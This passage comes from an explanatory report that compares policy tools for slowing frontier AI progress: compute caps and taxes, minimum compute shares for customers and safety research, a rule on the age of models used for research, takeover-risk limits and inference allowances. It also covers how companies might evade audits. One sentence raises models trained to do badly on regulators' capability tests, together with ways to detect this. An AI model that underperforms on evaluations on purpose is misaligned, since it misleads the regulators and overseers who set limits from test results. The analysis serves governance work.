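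A company that values each extra block of 10²⁶ FLOP at $120 million would stop at 6 × 10²⁶, because the next block would cost it $150 million including tax. With the cap alone, it would use the full 10²⁷ and want more. The tax therefore reduces the number of companies with a reason to break the cap. But a company that values each block at $400 million would still gain $350 million by hiding one above the cap.

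The tax also gives companies a reason to cheat below the cap, because each block in the top band that a company passes off as inference saves it $100 million. Auditors need complete records of research computing to enforce either the cap or the tax. They also have to know which companies are related, because five separate companies using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each would owe no tax. An audit would probably not catch two of the evasions described earlier, small research jobs disguised as inference and cooperation between independent companies.

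Calero would raise a company's cap if it produced an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage faster progress. This rewards safety research, but someone has to judge the argument. Someone also has to adjust the caps and rates as evidence comes in. He suggests circuit breakers that trigger automatically at set thresholds, or a timetable that applies unless officials override it.

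For unemployment, he proposes a separate tax on AI use that rises with the model's capability. He is less sure of this tax, partly because capability is hard to measure and partly because customers can switch to open-weight models. If a service costs $1.00 and a customer can get equally good answers from its own computers for $1.30, any tax above 30 percent will drive the customer away.

### Minimum shares and older models

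In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that works partly like a tax, though it includes no tax. After a complete pause, or instead of one, each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including making models more capable. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI has fully automated software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

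A company that wanted one more unit of computing for capability research would have to add 20 units, of which 14 would serve customers and five would go to safety. If customers pay for their 14, the company pays for the other six to get one for capability research, which is equivalent to a 500 percent tax. Under the delay formula given earlier, with fixed budgets and costs falling threefold a year, a tax of that size would cause a delay of about 20 months. The rule doesn't limit total computing, so a company that tripled all its computing could triple its capability research.

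Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. Requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code solves this problem, because a company would pay the full cost of any capability research it slipped in and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company published its work. Some secrets, such as a model's architecture, would be exempt, and companies could ask for more exemptions. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it.

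The minimum for outside customers is harder to check. Auditors would have to see the computing records, confirm that the customers are real and make sure that they don't pass their results back to the developer. A friendly outside company could buy computing, use it to generate training data and give the data to the developer. The proposal therefore forbids developers to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Companies could still generate a lot of data before the rule began and keep making inference more efficient afterward. They might also train models to do badly on the capability tests that regulators use to set the minimums. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems review the company's work.

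An alternative rule would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Its effect depends on how fast AI is improving. If the usefulness of new models to researchers doubles every three months, a nine-month-old model is an eighth as useful as the latest one. If it doubles every three years, the older model is about 84 percent as useful. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore accept the rule without expecting it to slow research much. The public would also often get a new model before the company could use it for research, the reverse of what happens now.

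To enforce this rule, auditors would need to see what AI systems do throughout the company and decide which work counts as research. They would also need to verify each model's age, and a hash of its weights recorded when training ended would be enough to do that. An employee could still consult a newer model on a private computer. Companies would also be tempted to mislabel other work as testing or safety research, which are exempt, and the AI Futures Project would drop these exemptions if companies abused them.

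For the long term, the project prefers a rule that limits risk itself, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If the limit for three companies together is a 40 percent risk over 18 months, each company's limit is roughly 1 percent a month. Such a rule would reward safer methods as well as slower progress. But it relies on judgment, and the project concedes that a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Bribery or bias would be easier to prove under a rule about shares of computing, because those figures are either right or wrong.

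### Allowances for efficiency

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances for the power that large companies use for inference. They aim to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They exclude training because they think capping it would harm research. They estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer 2.5 billion prompts. That is an average of 35 megawatts, so OpenAI would need 35 one-megawatt allowances.

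Each company would get free allowances according to this formula:

allowances = operations performed × benchmark power per operation × assistance factor

The assistance factor lets officials reward clean energy or penalize past violations. Companies that use less power per operation than the benchmark would have allowances to sell.

In one model of an allowance program, a company provably does less computing when allowances have a price. The company's results improve with computing at a rate set by k, each operation costs a, and an allowance for one operation costs b. Without the program the company performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, and with it (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). If k = 1 and the allowance costs as much as the operation, computing falls by 29 percent.

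But the proof assumes that a company's allowances are fixed, whereas under the formula they grow with its computing. A company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough allowances to cover each extra operation. A more efficient company gets more than it needs, so it gains by computing more. If officials used a rolling two-year average, as the EU does, the extra allowances would still arrive, only later. Like Sweden's refunds for nitrogen oxides, Bornstein and Bedi's program could make companies more efficient, but it would not cap their activity.

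Auditors would have to measure both the electricity and operations used for inference. Companies would have a reason to overstate their operations, or run useless ones, because this would earn them allowances and make them look more efficient.

Companies would also gain by recording inference as training, which needs no allowances. Under Calero's rules and the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, they gain by recording training as inference. If a government capped research and taxed inference, either label would therefore have a drawback. A 10 percent tax would be too low to stop the cheating, since it would cost a company only $5 million on a $50 million block of computing, while hiding that block of research could be worth $350 million. The tax would be more useful for the records it produced. To collect it, officials would need to know which customers had paid for the inference, and the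 cap's auditors could then investigate any large block of computing with no customers.
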